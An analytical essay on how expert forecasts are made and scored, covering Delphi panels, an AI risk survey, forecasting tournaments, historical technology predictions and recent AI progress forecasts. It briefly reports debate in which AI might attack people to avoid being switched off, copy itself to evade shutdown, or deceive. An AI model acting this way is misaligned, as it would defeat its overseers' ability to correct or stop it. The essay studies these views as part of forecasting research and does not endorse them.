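In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains what each feature is meant to prevent. In ordinary meetings, the people who talk most have the most influence, although they rarely know more than the rest. Anonymity removes that advantage and makes it easier to contradict a senior colleague. Written feedback leaves out talk that serves participants' own interests rather than the problem. The organisers calculate the group's answer, so nobody has to give in to produce one.

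Anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure to agree. Only experts whose answers fall outside the interquartile range have to write a defence. A tired expert can avoid that work by changing their answer, and can see from the range exactly how far to move.

### Whether the later rounds improve accuracy

A group's median is always at least as close to the truth as half of its members' answers, because every answer on the side of the median away from the truth has an error at least as large. The median can therefore be more accurate than many of the members' answers before they share their views, so Delphi is worth the trouble only if the final median is more accurate than the first.

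In 1968, Dalkey compared anonymous feedback with face-to-face discussion in ten experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students, in 14 groups of 11 to 30, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style factual questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate.

Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found that Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. If Delphi made no difference, it would win at least 12 of 14 untied comparisons less than 1% of the time, but at least five of six about 11% of the time. The evidence that it beats averaging is therefore stronger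 than the evidence that it beats discussion, unless many disappointing results went unpublished. These counts don't measure the size of any improvement, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), published by RAND, where the method originated, was much harsher. Sackman judged Delphi by the usual standards for experiments, sampling and questionnaires, called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it. The later count answers part of this criticism by showing that laboratory versions often work. But Rowe and Wright warn that those versions differ from the original method in ways that make their results hard to generalise.

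Experts might gain more than Dalkey's students did, because they have better reasons to exchange. They might also gain less, because some of the students probably half-remembered the right answer to an almanac question, while experts forecasting when AGI will arrive have no answer to remember.

### Who changes their mind

The results of experiments on social influence appear to conflict. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland five times in a row and let some of them see others' estimates between rounds. Those students' answers became more alike and their confidence rose, but the group's answer did not become significantly more accurate.

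Becker and colleagues ran an online experiment with more than a thousand people, reported in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). Seeing others' estimates made the group's average more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections. In centralised networks, where one person's estimate reached everybody, the average tended to move towards that estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

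Much of the difference depends on who revises. Suppose the right answer is 100, and five people guess 90, 110, 150, 200 and 250, which average 160:

| Who revises | New guesses | New average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 125, 135, 155, 180, 205 | 160 |
| Only the three worst guessers move halfway to the average | 90, 110, 155, 180, 205 | 148 |
| Everyone else moves halfway to the person who said 250 | 170, 180, 200, 225, 250 | 205 |

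The guesses end up closer together in every row, but the average improves only when the better guessers are more stubborn. Becker and colleagues found this pattern in their participants. Dalkey's results also fit it, since how far the students moved their guesses depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the median. The results of Lorenz and colleagues look more like the first row, but their groups had only 12 members each, so a small gain would have been hard to detect.

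Nobody knows whether the better forecasters of AI risk are also the more stubborn ones. Some may stick to their forecasts because they know more, and others because they have defended the same number in public for years. Delphi's anonymity helps prevent the error in the third row, but it can't guarantee the improvement in the second row.

A panel's estimates can also converge because people leave. Suppose ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 8, 10, 30 and 50%, and the organisers keep asking those at both ends to justify their estimates. If the two at each end get tired of this and drop out, the range shrinks from 1–50% to 3–10% and the mean falls from about 12% to 6%, although nobody has changed their mind.

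### A Delphi panel on AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland ran between September and November 2025. The study's 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

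The team invited 826 people from its own database or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

The experts only rated the severity of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each of the 24 risks. Dalkey's experiments give this design some support, because groups whose members rated themselves more competent on a question tended to answer it more accurately. But Saeri and colleagues point out that people who specialise in a danger may also be unusually worried about it.

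For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or something the team considered comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. If no new precautions were taken, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With practical, cost-effective precautions, that figure fell to 12%, but the mean for every risk was still at least 5%.

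These results don't mean that experts expect mass death, because a cyberattack that cost just over $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. The team originally set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after learning that some of the risks already do more damage than that each year. LEAP asked only about deaths on a huge scale, and its median estimate for 2030, assuming slow progress, was far lower.

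A reader also cannot add up the 18 risks. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 21.5% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for an overall figure, and they warn against inferring one.

Of the experts who started, 21% dropped out along the way and 214 finished all three rounds. In the later rounds, panel members saw charts of the others' answers and the written reasons for them. Saeri and colleagues do not say in their methods how far the answers then moved. They have published their data, so other researchers could check this and whether those who dropped out had been unusually worried or unusually calm. Unchanged answers are hard to interpret because the team filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, and some experts may have just left them alone.

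The panel agreed most about who is very vulnerable to AI risks and who has the main responsibility for preventing them. It disagreed much more about catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues write that the experts "diverge sharply" on how likely the worst outcomes are, and they think Delphi exposes this disagreement without resolving it. The 10% figures are averages of these conflicting views. Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most, and no more than 27% of the experts chose any one risk.

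Some of the experts' comments help explain the disagreement. Some experts thought AI that pursues goals in conflict with human goals was unlikely to cause disaster but could do so very quickly, while others found the idea implausible for current systems. One expert, commenting on a different risk, asked whether the panel should measure harm absolutely or against a world without AI. Clearer instructions could have answered that question, but would not have settled whether AI can develop dangerous goals.

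### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave its 169 participants stronger incentives to engage with each other. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They could win prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast well.

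Rose Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of debate, the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Sceptics in the teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that AI might attack first to avoid being switched off, and that it might need to succeed only once.

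The institute couldn't reward accuracy about the year 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more by correctly predicting what the other participants will say. The forecasters who did this best were less worried than the rest. In the top fifth of each group, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts.

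This could mean that the best judges are the least worried, but the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting the views of other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well.

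Different AGI timelines explain less of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts than one might expect. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. This assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure was still six times as high. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The two groups therefore seem to disagree partly about how soon a disaster would follow AGI.

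The two groups agreed more about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when they divided an imaginary extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

### Eight weeks between opponents

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. This was the 22-person project that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community.

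The participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In terms of odds, the sceptics' median rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, so neither side was much more stubborn than the other. Many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the project's arguments.

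Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance alone does not explain the gap. But a commenter on the institute's post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out that group's opening point, that survival requires many things to go right.

The groups also had different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought about the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and feared that humans would fare as badly against a more intelligent rival. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations, such as a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics'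 was 2450.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Paying attention to peers can be sensible, since they may notice evidence one has missed. But if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group can keep its opinion long after the evidence contradicts it.

### Evidence from a failure to persuade

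Another commenter on the institute's post argued that if the case for danger can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably weak. Suppose a reader thinks the sceptics had a 50% chance of raising their forecasts substantially if the risk is high, because the arguments for it would then be better, and a 10% chance if it is low. The sceptics' failure to do so has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, so a reader who had given a high risk a 10% chance should lower this to about 6%.

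But the sceptics also failed to persuade the concerned group. If the same chances apply in reverse, this second failure has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and the reader's estimate returns to 10%. The stalemate is evidence for the sceptics' view only if they respond better to good arguments than the concerned group does. Their forecasting records give some reason to think they do, although those records come mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics. The commenter also suspected that AI safety researchers find it harder to give up their view, because the danger makes their work so important.

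The institute deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, and they were probably harder to persuade than most. The result therefore doesn't show how far an ordinary AI researcher would shift after eight weeks of debate.

If the two groups had instead agreed on 5%, a reader would still have needed to know why. They might have compromised because they had come to like each other or were tired of arguing, and then their agreement would have added nothing to the forecasts they started with. The agreement would have been much better evidence if the sceptics had named the argument that persuaded them, and if that argument had then persuaded other sceptics who read it alone without knowing what anyone else had concluded.

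## How earlier expert consensus about technology turned out

Nobody can yet say which side of those debates is right about 2100, but many older forecasts named dates that have since passed, and researchers have scored the accuracy of those forecasts.

Famous quotations are poor evidence of how accurate expert forecasts have been. Someone who thinks sceptical experts lack imagination can quote Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In 1933 he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine", and nine years later a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, is a useful example for the opposite case, because he wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke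 Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting take this form, with each side listing the forecasts that suit it. Anyone could compile either list whether experts were usually right or usually wrong. A fairer test is to take a whole set of forecasts recorded in advance, including the dull ones, and count how many came true.

### Lists of forecasts, scored afterwards

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a Delphi exercise at RAND in which 82 experts, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, answered up to four rounds of questions. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Together the panels expected a permanent base on the Moon and widely accepted personality-changing drugs by 1984, and a landing on Mars and "high-IQ machines" by 2000.

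Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 forecasts from that study. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the stated date, so a forecast made in 1964 for 1984 could be off by six years either way. Only 11 of the 61 succeeded, or 18%. (The report's table prints 16.4%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Mullins calculated that randomly chosen dates would have succeeded 21% of the time.

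In the 16 documents that Mullins examined, forecasts made by extending trend lines succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 17% for expert forecasts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 study, and the trend lines dealt with different questions, so the gap may be due as much to the questions as to the methods. World population allows a more direct comparison. Gordon and Helmer noted that their panel's forecast was well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. The panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion.

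Japan's government has run much larger Delphi surveys, roughly every five years since 1971. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reports that the first survey covered 644 topics and drew 2,482 responses, and that the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149 topics. Expert panels later judged that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part.

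The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) counts full and partial successes separately, about twenty years after each survey. Only 28% of the topics in the first survey had fully come true by then, and only 10% of those in the fifth. Some weren't yet due, since the surveys looked thirty years ahead. But the assessors could be generous in counting partial successes. In 1992, experts expected AI that mimics the brain's thought processes to arrive in 2017, and the assessors marked it as partly achieved by the end of 2009.

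The assessors didn't compare the predicted years with the actual ones, though some of Yokoo's examples show large errors in both directions. Experts in the 1977 survey expected a way to prevent the spread of cancer by 1993. Each later survey that Yokoo lists gave a later date, and the ninth gave 2023. But experts surveyed just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997 didn't expect livestock cloning of that kind until 2015. Yokoo thinks a panel's median is bad at anticipating breakthroughs because it doesn't show the views of the few people who see them coming.

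The best-known list appeared in a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. It contained 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate them. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) puts the share they judged accurate at about 45%. The judges rated "pervasive business use of computers" as accurate and human hibernation as inaccurate. The futurist Andy Hines later reviewed the same list alone and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close.

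Kahn and Wiener's 45% hit rate would be respectable if they had expected it, but they seem to have expected a much higher one. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that could be as high as 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they thought each of the first 100 was more than 83% likely, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

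Military forecasts from the 1990s seem to have done far better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. The test was lenient, because Kott and Perconti left out vague forecasts, removed the caveats from the rest, and ignored technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. They also counted a technology as available if any country had a fully tested system by 2020, even if no army used it. The 81 forecasts aren't a consensus either, since they include both a prediction that aircraft will carry powerful lasers and a prediction that they won't.

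### Why the hit rates disagree

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with the much lower one in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), where 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap. Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, required the event to happen near the stated date, so they counted a technology that arrived far too early as a failure, while Kott and Perconti counted it as a success.

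| Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND Delphi study, 1964 (Mullins) | Happened within 30% of the forecast period either side of the date | 18% |
| Kahn and Wiener's list, 1967 (Albright) | Judges' average rating was at least "good" | About 45% |
| Japan's first five Delphi surveys (Institute for Future Engineering) | Fully came true within about 20 years | 10–28% |
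| Same | Came true at least in part within about 20 years | 64–84% |
| Technology forecasts up to 10 years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Happened within 30% of the forecast period either side of the date | 38–39% |
| Technology forecasts more than 10 years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Same | 14% |
| Military forecasts from the 1990s (Kott and Perconti) | Existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

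Muehlhauser studied this record for Open Philanthropy, a funder that makes long-range forecasts itself, and concluded that we can learn very little from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Gordon and Helmer's panel expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be right or wrong depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and few had much reason to try hard, because the organisers seldom planned to check the answers. Nobody recorded what ordinary educated people would have predicted at the time, so we can't tell whether a hit rate of 45% reflects skill or easy questions.

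Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study but doesn't find its random-guess baseline convincing. The study's claim that every method beats guessing is even weaker, because the experts scored 17% and random guesses scored 21%. The statistical test only failed to show that the experts were worse.

Mullins reports that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues report the same. But a forecast's error can be measured in years only if the event has happened. In Mullins's data, the 19 expert forecasts with a measurable error came true about six years sooner than predicted, on average. That average leaves out human hibernation, which still hasn't arrived and would have shifted it the other way. Some of the "early" events had already happened when the forecast was made. For example, the 1964 panel predicted a light rocket weapon for soldiers, but armies had been using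 the bazooka since 1942.

Still, in three of these studies, forecasts about computing were unusually accurate. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with under half in other fields. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Fye and colleagues also found better results for computers and robots. Albright suspects that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising steadily, and its costs falling steadily, in 1967. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, adds that projecting the trends of the mid-1960s forward would have overestimated progress in almost every field and underestimated it only in electronics.

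*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that specialists in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. If that still holds, AI researchers' views on what their systems will be able to do deserve more weight than their views on how those systems will affect the world.

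### Cheap solar panels and expensive reactors

Cost forecasts for energy technologies are easier to score than forecasts about most inventions, because people have tracked the costs for decades. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts for six technologies with the actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from simple formulas. Under one formula, Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If it falls by 20% per doubling, ten doublings reduce it to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting level.

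The formulas gave central forecasts that were closer to the actual costs than the experts' forecasts, and ranges that contained those costs much more often. But both the formulas and the experts underestimated progress in almost every case. The most famous example is solar power, where the price of panels has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s.

Experts on nuclear power made the opposite mistake. According to a 2008 report by the US Congressional Budget Office, 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times as much to build as first estimated, even without the cost of borrowing. The median expert on the 1964 RAND panel expected controlled fusion power by 1986. Only a quarter of the panel expected it after 2000, but no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid today.

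One difference is how quickly people learn from their mistakes. A solar factory makes huge numbers of nearly identical panels, so a manufacturer can try a change and soon see whether it lowers the cost. A large reactor takes many years to build, and the next one may have a different design and face new safety rules. An engineer might work on only a handful in a career. Fusion researchers have had to wait for a series of enormous experimental machines.

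Public money also achieves more when it supports small, repeatable products. Governments supported both solar and nuclear power, but subsidies for solar panels increased production, which lowered costs and made the next round of subsidies cheaper. Fusion needed steady funding for decades before it could sell anything. In 1976 US planners warned that the lowest of several possible budgets might never lead to a practical fusion plant, and actual funding later fell below that level. Fusion forecasters were therefore wrong partly about politics, but this doesn't fully excuse them, since governments may have lost interest partly because progress was slow.

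Two cases can't show which of these features matters most, because solar power has all of them and fusion has none. Experts can also be too pessimistic about a goal while being too optimistic about a particular way of reaching it, as the solar experts were. Yokoo notes that Japanese experts expected large, highly efficient panels made of amorphous silicon by 1998, then by 2004, and that the panels had not arrived by 2009. Solar power became cheap mainly through crystalline silicon instead.

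AI development looks more like solar power than fusion, because developers can test new models quickly and private companies pay for most of the work. This is a reason to take steady trends in AI capabilities seriously, even when experts find the implications hard to believe. It doesn't help much with forecasts of catastrophe, because nobody could try again after one.

### Warnings of danger

There is much less evidence about how expert warnings turned out than about how expert hopes did. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they might create dangerous microbes. The next year about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions, and no epidemic followed.

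On its own, that outcome could mean either that the biologists were wrong or that the precautions worked. But the US government began relaxing its rules within a few years, laboratories did vastly more of this work with weaker precautions, and there was still no epidemic. So the danger from ordinary experiments was probably much smaller than the biologists had feared, though that was hard to know in 1974.

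Experts weren't worried enough about the ozone layer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979 but only 2–4% in 1984. The following year British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third each spring, which no model had predicted. Someone who followed the trend in expert opinion would have become less worried just as the evidence of serious damage arrived.

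Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to underestimate the effects of global warming, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". They cite several examples and suggest that norms of restraint and objectivity make researchers avoid dramatic claims. They also acknowledge some overestimates, and their cases are not a random sample of climate forecasts, so the evidence for a general bias is suggestive at best.

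AI researchers may feel the same pressure. But the climate record is a weak reason to raise their estimates, because measurements can't expose exaggeration in a forecast of extinction the way they can in climate science.

Scores for climate forecasts also depend heavily on how they treat the forecasters' assumptions. Mullins counted only 4 successes among 15 forecasts from the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, published in 1990. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature made between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 were consistent with what happened. The scientists had understood the climate better than they had predicted what people would do to it, so the number rose to 14 when Hausfather and colleagues adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences.

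The main difficulty in judging forecasts of a danger that people try to prevent is that a good warning can lead them to prevent it. In 1964 the RAND panel on war prevention gave a 10% chance of another major war within ten years. There was none, which fits a true risk of 10%, a true risk of 1%, or a larger risk that diplomats reduced.

A warning is easier to judge if it predicts something that can be measured before the disaster. Chemists could measure the chemicals that destroy ozone and watch the damage grow. Newman and colleagues (2009) used a model to estimate that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if governments had not agreed in 1987 to phase those chemicals out. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI, because there is no tested theory of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

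The nearest thing to a systematic record of false alarms is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). It examined 88 alleged cases of regulators acting against a danger that turned out not to exist, and found only four clear ones. But in many of the others the danger remained uncertain, and the volume's purpose was to defend early action. The chapter also considered only warnings that had led to regulation, which were probably more reliable than average. It refutes the idea that most such warnings are false, but it doesn't show what share of all expert warnings are true.

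### Early predictions of AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. They reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed, which suggested that AI experts knew nothing useful about timing.

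AI Impacts found in 2016 that this comparison rested on a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Another problem is that the data include only people who chose to publish a date, and someone who expects AI in 20 years has more reason to do so than someone who expects it in 200.

Simon's forecast and others like it failed, which is a fair warning against trusting a confident date. But human-level AI did not exist by 2012, so every predicted date that had passed by then was too early. Any forecasts that were too pessimistic had named years still to come. A list of failed predictions would therefore contain only optimistic ones, even if the field as a whole had been too pessimistic.

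### Base rates and their limits

A base rate, the share of similar cases in which something happened, can be a useful starting point. When experts say that a technology is very likely to exist in 20 or 30 years, Kahn and Wiener's record suggests starting near 50%, or higher for steady progress in computing. When experts name a year more than a decade away, the chance that the technology arrives within 30% of the forecast period on either side of that year is probably between 15% and 40%. For a panel in 2026 that names 2046, that range runs from 2040 to 2052.

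These rates aren't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, which also depends on how often technologies arrive when experts have not predicted them. Nobody has counted the innovations that Kahn and Wiener left out. If 20% of all the innovations they could have listed arrived by 2000, being on their list raised the odds of arrival from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 0.82 (45 to 55), a likelihood ratio of 3.3. But if 45% of all those innovations arrived, being on the list didn't change the odds.

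A forecaster also has to decide which past cases AI resembles. Someone who expects human-level AI to come from steady improvements to current systems can point to the 80% success rate of forecasts about computers and communications. For someone who thinks it needs a new idea, better comparisons are cloning, which experts predicted 18 years too late, or preventing the spread of cancer, which they predicted at least 16 years too early. None of these records gives a base rate for human extinction, because forecasts can be scored only if humans survive.

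## How well AI experts' forecasts have scored

AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters have made many short-range forecasts about AI since 2016, and enough deadlines have passed to compare them with events. Todd (2026) made this comparison for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

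The conclusion suits Todd, who had argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused Todd of repeating company hype. The original forecasts mostly support Todd's account, though a few of the comparisons are weaker than they look.

### Test scores and task lengths

FrontierMath is a set of problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. AI scored about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

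The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, about five years earlier than forecast. But that score meant 5 problems out of 15, so the model's underlying success rate could have been anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, possibly because the set of problems changes over time.

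METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long they take human experts. Todd writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI got there in April. That is true of the public's forecast, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The result METR published in May, 3 hours 6 minutes, was still below both medians, though in less than three weeks AI had covered most of the growth the two groups expected for the year.

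Todd scored many of these forecasts before their deadlines, when they can be shown to be too low but not yet too high. For example, a forecast that models would score 75% by 2030 is already too low once a model scores 94%. The old lists of failed AI predictions had the opposite bias, toward forecasts that were too high.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* avoids this problem because all its questions resolved at the end of 2025. Its 421 forecasters, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, were not typical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The table compares some of their median forecasts with LEAP's.

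| Measure and deadline | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing reported faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified), end of 2025 | Same | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld), end of 2025 | Same | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench), end of 2025 | Same | 62% | 82% |
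| FrontierMath, 2030 | LEAP experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% task length, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

Forecasts with a fixed deadline erred in both directions, although the two largest errors were underestimates. People who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Forecasts could be too optimistic even on FrontierMath, where Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved as no.

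### Revenue and the wider economy

Forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But even if they had tripled the correct figure, which was at the high end of the growth rates they mentioned, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Todd reports that superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

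A wrong starting figure matters more in another of Todd's examples. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey gave forecasters a figure of 2% for late 2024, but a later version of the source put it at about 4.1%. The forecasters had therefore expected AI use to double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, AI use grew by only about 40%, so they overestimated the growth even though they underestimated the level.

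Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

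National economies usually change slowly, so forecasting that they will takes little skill. Still, some forecasters have expected too much change. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of a forecasting tournament on Metaculus found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Evidence that experts underestimated progress on benchmarks therefore doesn't show that they underestimated change in other areas.

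### The miss in mathematics

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. That forecast was about 28 years too late. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop the language used to check every step by computer, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*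 (2026).

A researcher whose median was 2054 may still have thought 2026 was possible. If they thought the breakthrough had the same chance of coming each year until it came, a 50% chance within 30 years implies about a 4.5% chance within the first two. The forecast missed badly, but events with a 4.5% chance do happen.

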